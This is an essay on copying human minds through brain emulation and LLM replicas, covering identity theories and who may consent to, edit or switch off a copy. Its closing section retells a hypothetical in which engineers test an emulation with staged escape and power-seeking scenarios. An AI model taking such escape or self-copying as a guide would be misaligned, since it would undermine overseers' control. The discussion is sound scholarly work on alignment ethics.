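# Copying and extending human minds with AI: consent, identity and control

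## Emulations, replicas and extensions: what can be copied today

A copy of a person is any system meant to think, answer or act as that person. So far people have made such copies only by giving an AI model someone's words and having it imitate them. Another method, scanning a brain and running its structure as software, is still being researched and has reached roughly the fruit fly brain. Both kinds of copy raise questions about personal identity that philosophers have argued over for centuries, and practical questions about whose wishes the copy should follow, who may consent to its making, and who may switch it off.

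The original is the biological person who is copied. An emulation, or upload, is a copy made by scanning a brain and running what the scan finds on a computer. A replica is an AI model that has been prompted with or trained on a person's words, answers or records. It is also called a "digital twin" or "digital duplicate".

An extension is an AI tool that does part of a living person's remembering, reasoning or deciding. One example is an assistant that keeps years of someone's notes, drafts their replies and reminds them what they promised. It does not replace the person, who can still overrule it, but after enough years it may be hard to tell whether the person or the tool did the thinking.

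Two more terms concern control. A principal is the person whose wishes or interests an agent is supposed to serve. For example, a lawyer's principal is the client. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its principal wants or values.

### How an emulation would be made

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. Given the same inputs and starting conditions, a simulation produces the same outputs as the original system, but not necessarily through the same internal causes. An emulation produces the same outputs by reproducing the system's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biological detail. Nobody knows how much detail is needed. Neurons and their connections might be enough, or a faithful emulation might also need to include hormones, glia (non-neuronal cells) or individual molecules.

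Researchers first record the activity of as many neurons as they can while the brain is alive, because they will later need to know how the cells behave as well as how they connect. The next steps destroy the brain. Technicians fix it chemically to preserve its structure, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each section with an electron microscope, which can resolve single synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. AI software aligns the images and traces each neuron from section to section, and people then correct its mistakes, a slow job called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a complete wiring diagram of the brain.

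A wiring diagram made with electron microscopy shows little of the chemistry that determines how strongly a synapse acts or how readily a neuron fires, so modellers have to assign each neuron a rule of behaviour. In one of the simplest, the "leaky integrate-and-fire" rule, the model neuron adds up incoming signals, its charge leaks away over time, and it fires and resets if the charge reaches a threshold. More elaborate rules track the flow of ions through the cell's membrane. If recordings from the living brain exist, modellers tune these rules until the model's activity matches them. Otherwise they have to infer the settings from structure, and many different settings are consistent with the same structure.

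Finally, the model needs a body, either robotic or simulated in a virtual world. Events around the body excite the model's sensory neurons, its output neurons move the body, and the movement changes what the body senses next.

Because the scan destroys the brain, a human emulation made this way could start running only after the original person had died. This matters for consent and control, because a living person could come into conflict with their own emulation only if someone invented a scan that left the brain intact.

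### Where brain emulation stands

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a neurotechnology company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fruit fly that follows taste cues towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off itself, walks on and eats. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the brain as a leaky integrate-and-fire model with about 140,000 neurons and roughly 50 million connections. Its wiring comes from an adult female fly mapped by the FlyWire project, whose main 2024 paper covers 139,255 proofread neurons. Every 15 milliseconds the software passes signals between this brain and a simulated body with 87 joints.

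The simulated brain controls less of the fly's behaviour than the video suggests. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, produce the walking. A real fly has more than a thousand neurons that carry commands down from the brain. Eon uses a handful of them to control speed, turning, grooming and feeding, and its engineers chose by hand how strongly each one acts. The visual system is connected but barely affects behaviour, so the company calls its activity somewhat "decorative". Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. The simulation is also not a copy of any individual fly, because the wiring came from one animal and the body shape from an X-ray scan that another project had made.

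*'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, an article on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, describes an experiment that Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington posted about two weeks after Eon's announcement. The team attached a model of a nematode worm's nervous system, some 300 neurons, to a virtual fly body and used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to get the combination to walk, which it did. A realistic gait is therefore poor evidence that the brain behind it is a fly's. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning, whereas Eon's account describes imitation and hand-set links, but the objection applies in either case because the training could be supplying what the brain model lacks. The evidence for feeding and grooming is stronger, since an earlier version of the brain model, with no body attached, had already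 recovered much of the circuitry for both from the wiring. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, conceded that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly".

A better map followed in September 2026, when an international consortium published the wiring of a male fly's whole central nervous system. Its brain and nerve cord are joined through an intact neck, so researchers can follow a signal from the eyes to the legs. *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), from the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, reports 166,700 neurons and the equivalent of 44 years of human work. At that rate a human brain, with its 86 billion neurons, would take more than 20 million years of work, though AI is quickly reducing the proofreading needed. Just under five percent of the male's brain neurons are specific to males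 or differ in form between the sexes, yet they help produce markedly different behaviour. If such small differences in wiring matter that much between male and female flies, they may also matter between two people, and a copy of a person might have to reproduce them.

No one has come close to emulating a human. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. It contains roughly 16,000 identified cells, and proofreaders have finished 104 of them. Images of an entire human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). Some research groups have run simulations with about as many neurons as a human brain, but these use simplified cells to test the computers and do not copy any person.

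Cost may be an easier obstacle to overcome than recording brain activity. Mapping a neuron cost an estimated $16,500 in the first worm connectome and roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. The project's short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), projects a fall towards $1 by 2030, which would still put a human connectome at around $100 billion. No team has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain individually and at the same time, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to keep such recordings of whole mammalian brains extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Anyone building a human emulation would therefore have to infer from structure how most of a person's neurons behave, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. The summary describes emulations of animals with under a million neurons as possible within the decade. For humans,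 the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests a few decades.

The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that on 2 November 2026 Stanford University's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute announced a project to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. It adds that questions remain about the project's usefulness and feasibility. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes a single model, fitted to data from many volunteers, that predicts how human brains respond to sights, sounds and tasks. Headlines call this a "digital twin" of the human brain, but the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* reserves "digital twin brain" for a model built from one specific person's brain data and updated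 as new measurements come in, a definition the Stanford model would not meet.

On present evidence, the Stanford project's model will not be an emulation. The project relies on high-field MRI and on sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, and Zanichelli and colleagues judge such non-invasive methods too coarse to resolve single neurons. The Stanford team hopes that combining the two kinds of recording with rich behavioural data will produce a finer model than either could alone, perhaps rivalling what electrodes inside the skull could show, but it has not yet tested this.

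### How a replica is made

The maker of a replica collects what a person has said or written, gives it to a language model, and has the model answer as that person would. This process doesn't require a brain scan.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built AI replicas of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours about their life story and their views on current issues, generating follow-up questions as it went. The transcripts average 6,491 words. Participants also completed a long social survey and a personality questionnaire and played economic games for real money. To query someone's replica, the researchers put the interview, the survey answers or both into the model's prompt, told it to imitate that person, and asked a question whose answer they had held back.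 The late 2026 version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

A replica of this kind is an unmodified general-purpose model plus a file about one person. Anyone who edits the file or moves it to a newer model therefore alters the replica, whether or not the person knows.

The other method is fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's internal numbers using extra examples. A maker can fine-tune a model on a person's own messages so that it picks up their turns of phrase. Park and colleagues instead fine-tuned a smaller model on other participants' interviews and answers, which made it better in general at predicting survey responses from interviews. Information about the person being copied was still only in the prompt, so part of the replica's accuracy came from other people's data.

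Delphi, an American start-up, sells coaches, authors and executives replicas of themselves. A customer uploads writing, podcasts and videos, and followers can put questions to the "digital mind" by text or voice. Consent and control are easier to establish here than in most other cases, because the customer is alive, has asked for the replica and can correct it.

A replica captures only what has left a trace in its source material: opinions, tone, and the events someone chose to talk about. Zanichelli and colleagues use a language model trained on a diary to show what is missing. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, such a model would most likely invent something plausible, whereas a true emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none. A diary holds far less information than its writer's brain, and many different brains could have produced the same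 pages. A more capable model will make better guesses about what the diary leaves out, but it will still have to guess. There is also a gap between what people say and what they do. In the study by Park and colleagues, interviews and surveys improved predictions of people's attitudes and personality but not of what they did when money was at stake.

### Why the usual picture of alignment fails

Copies of human minds undermine each of the assumptions that discussions of alignment usually make: that there is one human with reasonably settled wishes, that a separate machine either serves those wishes or doesn't, and that the human can look at what the machine did and object.

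If a woman's brain is preserved and scanned at death and the emulation works, it will remember signing the consent form, and it will remember her house, children and bank account as its own. If told to serve its principal, it may answer that it is the principal. A replica of her could give the same answer, but that would be very weak evidence that it is her, because it was instructed to talk like her. Zanichelli and colleagues note that some researchers hope AI systems modelled on the human brain would be easier to align with human values. They may be, but that does not settle whether this emulation should follow the woman's earlier wishes, her heirs' wishes or its own.

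People also change. When participants in Park and colleagues' study answered the same survey questions again after two weeks, they gave a different answer about one time in five. Over ten years a person may lose a faith, marry, or come to regret what they told an interviewer. A replica made from the old transcript would keep giving the old opinions, and so would be faithful to the person they used to be. A copy that learns can also change, but in a different direction from the person.

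The person a replica is based on may be unable to tell the family that it has got her wrong, because she has died or can no longer speak after a stroke. Whoever holds the account, whether a relative, a hospital or a company, then decides what counts as a mistake.

How to handle such cases depends on what one takes a copy to be, and there are five main views:

- A copy that preserves enough of someone's psychology is that person, and its wishes are the person's own.
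- A copy is a new person, who starts out with the original's memories but has separate interests and claims.
- A copy is a representative, which speaks or acts for the original and has only the authority the original gave it.
- A copy is a product made from someone's data and likeness, and the rights in question belong to the people whose data and likeness it uses.
- An AI tool that someone relies on closely enough is part of that person's own mind, so that tampering with it is tampering with them.

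## The view that a copy is the same person

If a copy can be the same person as the original, a woman whose brain is scanned at her death survives as the emulation made from the scan. The emulation would own her house, owe her debts and be bound by her promises. The case for this view starts with the question of what makes an adult the same person as a child who had a smaller body, different opinions and few of the same atoms.

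"Same" has two meanings here. Two new coins from one mint are qualitatively identical because they have the same features, but they are still two coins. Numerical identity means being one and the same thing, as when the coin in your pocket is the one a shopkeeper handed you yesterday. An emulation with all of the woman's memories and habits would be qualitatively like her in mind, but it would be her only if it were numerically identical to her.

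### Memory and psychological continuity

John Locke argued in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* that someone who is conscious of a past experience is the same person who had it. In his example, a prince's soul enters a cobbler's body and brings the prince's memories with it. The neighbours would take this man for the cobbler, but Locke thought he would be the prince, and responsible only for what the prince had done.

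Memory alone is too simple a test. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid described a general who remembers his first campaign as a young officer but has forgotten a flogging he received as a boy. When he was that officer, he still remembered the flogging. By Locke's test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, yet the general is not the boy, which is impossible.

Later philosophers replaced direct memory with psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention, belief and character. On this view, the general is continuous with the boy through the officer, even if he has forgotten being the boy. Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped most of the modern debate, tested the idea with a teletransporter. The machine scans a traveller's body, destroys it and sends the data to Mars, where another machine builds an exact duplicate from new matter.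 The person who steps out remembers pressing the button. Parfit held that this is "about as good as ordinary survival" (quoted in Karpus and Strasser, *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, 2025). He thought any cause of the continuity would do, so it did not matter that a machine rather than a living brain had preserved the memories. Uploading replaces the new body with a computer, so anyone who accepts the teletransporter has little reason to reject an upload, provided that the emulation is conscious.

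### Replacing neurons one at a time

The philosopher David Chalmers gives the best-known argument that someone could survive the move to a computer. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines tiny devices entering a living brain. Each one attaches to a neuron, learns how it responds to its neighbours, and then takes its place, until no biological neurons remain. The person stays awake and behaves exactly as before throughout.

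Chalmers first asks what would happen to consciousness as devices gradually replaced a person's neurons. If it vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron, or part of one, would have to end it, which he finds implausible. If it faded, the person would at some stage have lost, say, all experience of colour while still describing sunsets and sincerely reporting that nothing had changed. He finds this implausible too and concludes that consciousness would stay. The argument assumes that a device can reproduce everything a neuron contributes to behaviour. Someone who thinks consciousness is essentially biological can also accept that the person's reports would stay the same but hold that they would gradually become false.

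The argument about identity works the same way. Suppose that surgeons replace one percent of Dave's brain each month for a hundred months. Replacing one percent does not turn Dave into someone else, so Dave after one month is still Dave. The same holds for every later month, and if each Dave is identical to the one before, the wholly artificial Dave at the end is identical to the Dave at the start. A critic who says that Dave died has to identify the month when it happened. Smaller steps make this harder, because eventually the critic must claim that replacing one neuron can kill a person.

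The critic can reply that this is a slippery slope, like the argument that removing one grain never turns a heap of sand into something else, and that perhaps survival comes in degrees and Dave gradually dies. Chalmers answers that our brains replace their matter over the years anyway, so the critic's reply suggests that we gradually die in ordinary life too.

Chalmers then imagines the replacement happening faster. If Dave survives replacement over years, it is hard to see why he would not survive it over hours, minutes or seconds, or finally all at once. Chalmers thinks a critic's best objection is to this last step, on the grounds that a person survives only by passing through intermediate stages that are part brain and part machine. If the critic is right, the argument gives people who hope to be uploaded little reason to expect to survive, because the scans that researchers are working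 towards destroy the brain and involve no intermediate stages. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading but would hesitate to undergo a destructive scan.

### The branching problem

Software is easy to run twice, so two computers could each start an emulation, B and C, from the same scan of the original person, A.

1. B is psychologically continuous with A. If continuity is enough for identity, A is B.
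2. C is continuous with A in exactly the same way, so A is C.
3. If A is B and A is C, then B is C.
4. But B and C are two people. They run on different machines, B may be frightened while C is asleep, and an engineer can switch one off and leave the other running.
5. So psychological continuity is not enough for identity.

In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, Olson extends the result to a single upload. The procedure that produces B is the same whether or not anyone starts C. If it fails to move A into a computer when there are two copies, it is hard to see how it could succeed when there is one.

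Bernard Williams made the argument in the 1950s, before uploading was widely discussed. He imagined a man called Charles who wakes up with what seem to be Guy Fawkes's memories, all of them accurate. Charles's brother Robert could wake up in the same condition, and they cannot both be Fawkes. Nothing favours one brother over the other, so the most we can say is that both have become like Fawkes. Williams saw no reason to say more than this about Charles even if only Charles changed, and concluded that personal identity requires a continuing body.

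A simple repair is to say that continuity is enough for identity as long as there is no branching. Olson points out that a scan that left the brain unharmed would result in two continuers, the person who gets up from the scanner and the emulation. Under the no-branching condition, neither would be the original, so a painless scan would have ended someone's existence without anyone noticing, including the person who got up.

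Parfit accepted that the original is neither B nor C and denied that this is bad news. On his account, people who want to survive want someone in the future to be related to them by psychological connectedness and continuity, which he called relation R. A has that relation to both B and C, so having two such successors is not like dying, even though A is not strictly identical to either. This is not quite the view that a copy is the same person. The emulation has everything that mattered in being the woman, but once there are two successors, neither is her. Relation R also comes in degrees, so some questions about whether a person has survived will have no yes-or-no answer.

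Robert Nozick proposed in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) that a later person is you if they continue you closely enough and more closely than anyone else does. After a harmless scan, your closest continuer is the person with your body, but if the scan destroys your brain, it is the emulation. If two emulations continue you equally closely, neither is you. This matches what many people would say about each case, but it makes a person's identity depend on events elsewhere. An emulation could live as you for years and then discover that it had never been you, because a technician in another building had started a second copy at the same moment.

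David Lewis kept both identity and survival by counting people differently. He treated a person as a series of stages over time. If B and C later go separate ways, they were two people all along who shared their stages before the scan, as two railway lines can share track. This avoids the contradiction of one person being identical to two. But it also makes the number of people in a room depend on what happens later, so if a company is going to run two copies next year, two people are signing the consent form today.

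Michael Cerullo, who defends uploading, accepts what the others try to avoid, that one stream of consciousness can continue in two places. On his theory, called branching identity, a successor continues the original's consciousness if it has at least half of the original's psychological structure. He bases this threshold on neurology. People who lose one hemisphere of the brain seem to remain themselves, and surgery that disconnects the hemispheres seems to some observers to leave two centres of consciousness, though this is disputed. But if B and C each continue A and are not identical to each other, then continuing A is not numerical identity, and it is unclear what the theory offers that Parfit's does not. Cerullo concludes that a scan which destroys the brain is better than a harmless one, because a harmless one leaves a branch that will grow old and die, but the person on that branch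 might well disagree.

One could also deny that B and C are two people. If a person is a pattern, two computers running the pattern hold one person, just as two printed copies of *Moby-Dick* hold one novel. In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater argues that uploading is possible only if minds are abstract in this way. Olson replies that a pattern cannot wake up, change its mind or feel anything. When people move chairs from a square into a circle, the chairs get a new arrangement, but the square arrangement does not itself become round. Since people do change, Olson concludes that they are not patterns.

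Of these answers, Parfit's seems to me the one that asks for the least strange metaphysics, though it gives up the most.

For a single upload with no surviving brain, though, Parfit, Nozick, Lewis and Cerullo would all treat the emulation as at least as good as the original's survival. The proof therefore affects the usual case less than it first appears to. It rules out the claim that psychological continuity alone entitles a copy to be called the same person, no matter how many copies exist.

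### Organisms, brains and causes

Olson is an animalist: he thinks each of us is a biological organism, so he rejects uploading however many copies are made. An organism can replace all of its matter over time, as ours do, but not all at once, and nobody can move one by sending information about it. When technicians scan a brain, the organism stays behind, whether unharmed, damaged or dead. The same is true if we are brains, since a scan does not turn a brain into data.

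To show how odd it would be if uploading could move a person, Olson imagines two societies that each have a scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. The British society wants to interrogate a replica, because it would be cruel to interrogate Wittgenstein himself. The Austrian society wants to bring back Wittgenstein himself to attract tourists. Both would have to do exactly the same thing with the scan, so nothing would distinguish bringing Wittgenstein back from making someone new who is just like him.

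Animalism has a well-known difficulty of its own. If surgeons moved your brain into another body, most people would expect you to go with it, but an animalist has to say that you would be the body left without a brain. Someone who thinks we are brains avoids this problem and can still reject uploading.

The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that people could survive even gradual uploading. She and Joseph Corabi argue that to be uploaded, a person would have to stop existing in one place and start again in another, and that material things do not have such gaps in their existence. She thinks that replacing the brain piece by piece raises the same problem. Olson also doubts that people could survive being scanned and uploaded, but says he cannot understand their argument that gaps are impossible. A watch that a repairer takes apart and reassembles seems to be the same watch, which suggests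 that some gaps may be harmless, though its parts also stay the same.

Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, defends a position between these camps: people could survive gradual replacement but not a scan and a copy. Keith Wiley and Randal Koene had argued that this distinction is arbitrary. Replacing a brain at 1,000 neurons a second would take about 1,000 days, but one can imagine ever faster rates until the whole brain is replaced at once, and no particular speed seems to be the point at which the person dies. Weber replies that speed does matter for ordinary things. A car that gets new parts over the years is still your car, but if the garage throws everything away and assembles the same model from new parts, you have a different car. Weber argues that the underlying difference is how far a thing's earlier state causes its later state. In gradual replacement, the working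 brain helps cause its own next state at every step, while in a scan and a copy, outside machinery is almost entirely responsible for the result.

Weber's argument is persuasive only if people persist the way cars and trees do, which Parfit denied. If the argument is right, it counts against the only kind of human emulation anyone now has a plan for.

### What philosophers believe

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023, *Philosophers on Philosophy*). About 27% accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives having their brain replaced with a digital emulation, and about 54% towards the view that they die. For a teletransporter that uses new matter, about 35% favoured survival and 40% death. The extra doubt about uploading makes sense, since a person survives uploading only if a computer can be conscious,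 while a teletransported person still has an ordinary brain.

In an earlier survey of 931 philosophers in 2009, 38% favored the view that a person would survive teletransportation, and 31% favored the view that the person would die. The later survey reached a wider group, so the change does not show that individuals changed their minds. Chalmers reports that in 2009, 67% of those who held a psychological view of identity chose survival, compared with 12% of those who held a biological view. A poll cannot settle the question, but anyone who sold destructive uploading as a way to go on living would be promising customers something that more than half of these philosophers think is false.

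### Whether a replica could qualify in part

A replica built from someone's words preserves far less of the person than an emulation would, but it may preserve a little if survival comes in degrees. Karpus and Strasser develop this idea from Parfit. A person's beliefs, desires and memories can shape what a replica does, and each such link is a psychological connection. A replica with a few of these connections would extend what they call a "sliver" of personhood, too little to count as the person continuing.

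If psychological connections can hold only between beings that have experiences, an unconscious chatbot does not extend the person it copies, even slightly. Karpus and Strasser suggest that it could still pass on part of that person when people who talk to it sincerely adopt the person's beliefs. A book can do this too, but its author chose the words, whereas a chatbot predicts what the person would have said. Karpus and Strasser admit that their conclusion may seem absurd, since the same reasoning implies that parts of Jesus and Muhammad live on in their followers. One way to avoid this conclusion is to require that a person be able to form beliefs and intentions independently.

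The comparison with books suggests that a sliver matters little in practice. If every persuasive writer leaves slivers in thousands of readers, having one gives a reader no claim to the writer's house. Matching answers are also an unreliable way to count a replica's connections to the person, because Relation R requires that the later belief exist because of the earlier one. A language model may fill a gap in someone's file with what people of that age and background usually think. If the guess happens to be right, the answer matches, but the person's own belief didn't cause it. Some of the accuracy that Park and colleagues measured probably comes from such guesses.

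Strasser had helped build such a replica by fine-tuning GPT-3, an early language model, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Even experts found it hard to tell its answers from Dennett's. Dennett had consented on the condition that no third party would get access and that the replica would not outlive him, and the team deleted it after his death. He regarded replicas of people as counterfeits, but on the sliver view, the deletion he had asked for may have removed a small part of him.

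Iglesias and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension*, ask instead why people want a longer life. They name three goals: to keep having experiences, to leave a mark on the world, and to keep up relationships. They assume that a language model has no experiences, so a "digital doppelgänger" does nothing for the first goal, though it might partly serve the other two. In one of their examples, a writer with Alzheimer's disease who has a few lucid months left could rush to finish her novel, or she could spend the time training a doppelgänger to finish it in a way she would accept.

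Iglesias and colleagues also ask whether it could make sense to care about a doppelgänger for one's own sake. They start with two cases from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. In the first, a soldier facing a fatal mission can have a perfect biological duplicate made, and chooses before the copying which of them will go. McMahan expects most people to send the duplicate, which suggests that relation R is not all they care about. In the second, a missile will hit the Pentagon within a minute, and an employee there has just enough time to have a duplicate made in Alaska. McMahan expects most people to think this is better than leaving nothing behind. Iglesias and colleagues then replace the duplicate with a chatbot trained on everything the employee ever wrote or said, and ask whether the employee would still have a selfish reason to create it.

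They are unsure, but suggest that a person may have most reason to care about a future being with the same living brain, less about a conscious duplicate with the same psychology, and least about an unconscious doppelgänger that only behaves as the person would. Because each relation can be strong or weak, a doppelgänger that closely matches the writer's behavior could matter more to her than her own future self in late-stage dementia. That is plausible when her concern is the novel. It is much less plausible when her concern is pain, because she has good reason to fear what her body will feel in two years and no reason to fear anything on the doppelgänger's behalf.

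*The Authenticity Requirement* (2025) objects that using digital twins to secure these goods can defeat its own purpose. The doppelgänger may give the writer what she wants if her aim is for readers to have a good novel, but not if she wants to have written it herself. Her husband might likewise find comfort in the doppelgänger's messages, but he would not be receiving her attention. So a replica can carry out some of a person's projects without being even partly that person, and its usefulness is not evidence that the person has survived.

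### What the view implies for control

If an emulation is the same person as the woman who signed the consent form, its present values take priority, for the same reason that a patient's do after waking from surgery. She may rewrite her will, leave her religion or dismiss the trustee she appointed. Her earlier instructions have the same authority as anyone's old plans, although a later self can seriously conflict with an earlier one. The idea of aligning the emulation with its principal hardly applies, because the emulation is the principal. A company that retrained it to match her recorded opinions would alter a person's mind without permission, and switching it off permanently would kill her.

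Consent also becomes simpler on this view, because in agreeing to the scan she accepts risks to her own future, such as confusion, pain or lost memories, as people do before a dangerous operation. She could not accept those risks on behalf of a stranger. Once awake, she could withdraw her consent by refusing further tests or asking the operators to stop the program. If the operators start two emulations, each has the same claim to have given the original consent, and the view alone does not settle how they should divide her property or her vote.

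All of this depends on a theory that the woman cannot check before she signs. If Olson is right, she is agreeing to a procedure that will not save her and will create someone else, who never agreed to anything. Gradual replacement would lower that risk if it ever became possible. Today's replicas do not preserve enough of a person for their stated wishes to count as that person's present will, so any authority those wishes have must come from somewhere else.

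## The view that a copy is a new person with its own claims

On this view, an emulation is a different person from the woman who signed the consent form, so she made a decision about someone else's life. The emulation starts with her memories and attachments, but from the first moment it has its own fear, boredom and pain, which she does not feel. It also has interests that she does not share. She therefore cannot sign away its freedom, just as a mother cannot sign away her daughter's.

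One can take seriously the view that a copy is a new person without settling the whole dispute over identity. Even on Parfit's and Nozick's accounts, if two emulations are started from one scan, neither is the original.

This view requires that an emulation can be harmed. Anders Sandberg's *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014) proposes that, until anyone can tell, we assume an emulation may have whatever mental properties the original brain had and treat it accordingly. Researchers would then give an emulated mouse virtual painkillers wherever they would give a real mouse real ones, and an emulated human would get the protections of a human research subject. The rule is cautious because experimenting freely on an emulation that can feel could amount to torture, which is much worse than wasting time and money on being kind to one that can't.

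### Who can consent to each step

The original can consent to the scan, but everything after that happens to the copy.

Nobody can ask the copy before it wakes, so the woman's permission is more like a decision to have a child than like consent. Parents do not wrong a child simply by failing to ask her first, but they can wrong her through their reasons for having her and their plans for her. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, point out that a company creating an emulation for profit would differ from most parents in both respects, because it would make the emulation to be useful and could foresee harming it for other people's benefit. The company might reply that the emulation's life is good on the whole and that the alternative was no life at all. Bradley and Saad answer with an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in which someone who once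 helped a colleague get a pay rise still wrongs her if he punches her on the nose.

Once awake, the copy can say for itself whether it agrees to work. But its agreement means little if the people asking control the computer it runs on and will switch it off if it refuses.

Pausing a copy resembles putting a person under general anaesthesia. The copy feels nothing during the pause, and could reasonably agree to one with a fixed end. An open-ended pause is more serious, because the copy's friends grow old in the meantime and the operator may never restart the copy.

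A mind must consent to an edit before it is made. Approval given afterwards doesn't show consent if the edit produced that approval. Bradley and Saad add that when training changes a mind drastically, agreement at one stage does not show that the mind would still agree at the next.

A copy can consent to having technicians read its state to duplicate it, just as the woman could consent to being scanned. But the duplicate is another new person, and nobody has consented to its being woken, so each round of copying raises the same problem.

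Deletion is the hardest decision to delegate, since only the copy that will be deleted has its life at stake. Backups help less than they seem to, because restoring yesterday's backup might end one person and start another who remembers everything up to yesterday, rather than just erase a day of one person's memories. Bradley and Saad note that a company that saves backups to avoid destroying anyone creates more minds it must not destroy, with no obvious point at which it may delete any of them.

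Before the copy wakes, one could appoint a guardian who is independent of the operator and has the authority to stop the program or refuse an edit until the copy can decide. Children and unconscious patients have people who act for them like this. Bradley and Saad think a weaker version, a welfare officer inside the company, would help but fall well short, because the officer would have no say over customers, courts or other countries where the emulation might be running.

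### Whether remembering an agreement binds the copy

Operators can reply that they don't need to ask the emulation for consent again. It remembers reading the form, thinking about it for a week and signing, and it has the values that led to the signature.

If the copy is a different person, it accurately remembers a promise that somebody else made. If a surgeon implanted your memory of taking out a mortgage in a stranger's brain, the stranger would not owe the mortgage. The memory still matters as evidence, because a copy that remembers the woman's reasons probably understands the arrangement better than any newcomer could, and it may be glad to go along with it. But its agreement would be new consent, which the copy could withhold.

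The operator may object that the copy is inconsistent if it claims the woman's house but disowns her agreements. The two can be separated, as they are in inheritance law. Heirs receive what is left of an estate after creditors are paid, but they don't inherit a duty to do the dead person's job.

The other reply works even if the copy is the same person as the original. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody can sell himself into slavery, because the sale destroys the freedom that is the reason for respecting his bargains. American law reaches a similar result. The Thirteenth Amendment bans slavery and involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime, and in *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911) the Supreme Court struck down a law that in effect made it a crime to quit a job after taking an advance on the wages. An employee who walks out may owe money, but courts will not order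 her to return to work. A form that bound an emulation to work for ever, with no way to leave, would be void if applied to the woman herself, so it could hardly bind her copy.

This second reply is limited to arrangements that resemble servitude. It does not obviously cover a copy that agrees to do four hours' work.

### Copies made for one task

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes an economy run by brain emulations, or "ems". Many of them are "spurs", copies that an em makes for a single job and that end, or retire, when the job is done. A lawyer em with a long contract to check might split into two copies at nine in the morning. One reads the contract, reports the problems at one o'clock and stops, while the other spends the morning in court and carries on living.

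The usual objections to prior consent are weak here. The agreement is minutes old, so the spur's values have had no time to change. Before the split, the lawyer knew one of her successors would get the contract and accepted the arrangement for both. Hanson expects ems to regard the end of a spur as something like forgetting. People take sedatives before a medical procedure knowing they will remember none of it. On this account, an em deciding whether to make a spur is similarly deciding whether she wants to remember the morning.

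The comparison with sedation assumes that the spur and the lawyer in court are the same person, which the new-person view denies. A sedated patient wakes up and has forgotten what happened. The lawyer in court has forgotten nothing, because she never read the contract, and the spur who did read it never wakes up. If the spur says at five to one that she would rather continue, ending her takes away everything she has left, even though the lawyer in court loses nothing.

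The main question, then, seems to be whether the spur may change her mind. If she may not, the agreement is an irrevocable promise to die on schedule, which hardly any legal system would enforce against a human being. Letting her change her mind could make the practice acceptable, but an employer could no longer predict the costs. Retiring spurs instead of ending them would partly solve this problem. Hanson notes that an em running very slowly needs very little computing power, so an operator could afford to keep spurs running at a low speed. Merging the copies might be better still, because the lawyer would then remember both mornings. Roger Dearnaley, an essayist on the alignment forum LessWrong, argues in *3. Uploading* that copies a few hours or days apart could almost certainly be combined, though no one has shown that this is possible.

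Hanson expects employers to copy the most productive ems, and ems who do not mind ending would have an advantage. Nobody would have forced those ems to feel that way. But if a company interviews ten thousand people and makes a million copies of the one who never refuses, the copies' willingness is evidence of how the company chose them as much as of whether ending a spur is harmless.

### When alignment would be mistreatment

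Bradley and Saad use a story about an emulation to argue that the ordinary methods of making AI safe could be grave wrongs if the AI had moral standing. In 2080 a company called OpenMind averages brain scans from thousands of volunteers into one emulation, Emma. For a long time her mental life resembles dreaming or psychosis. When she becomes coherent, engineers stage situations to test what she would do with power. They let her believe she has escaped and has the chance to copy herself or wipe out her enemies. If she chooses badly, they erase her memory, adjust her parameters and try again. They attach fear or anxiety to unwanted thoughts until she stops having them. After this training, one stage of which lasts just under two years for the engineers and about ten million for Emma, the company puts her on the market.

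Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in the story. OpenMind creates Emma for use, destroys many versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, watches her thoughts, exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and denies her any political voice. To justify its conduct, OpenMind would have to avoid or defend all ten, and also show that it was not harming her in some further way that humans cannot imagine because none of them has a mind like hers.

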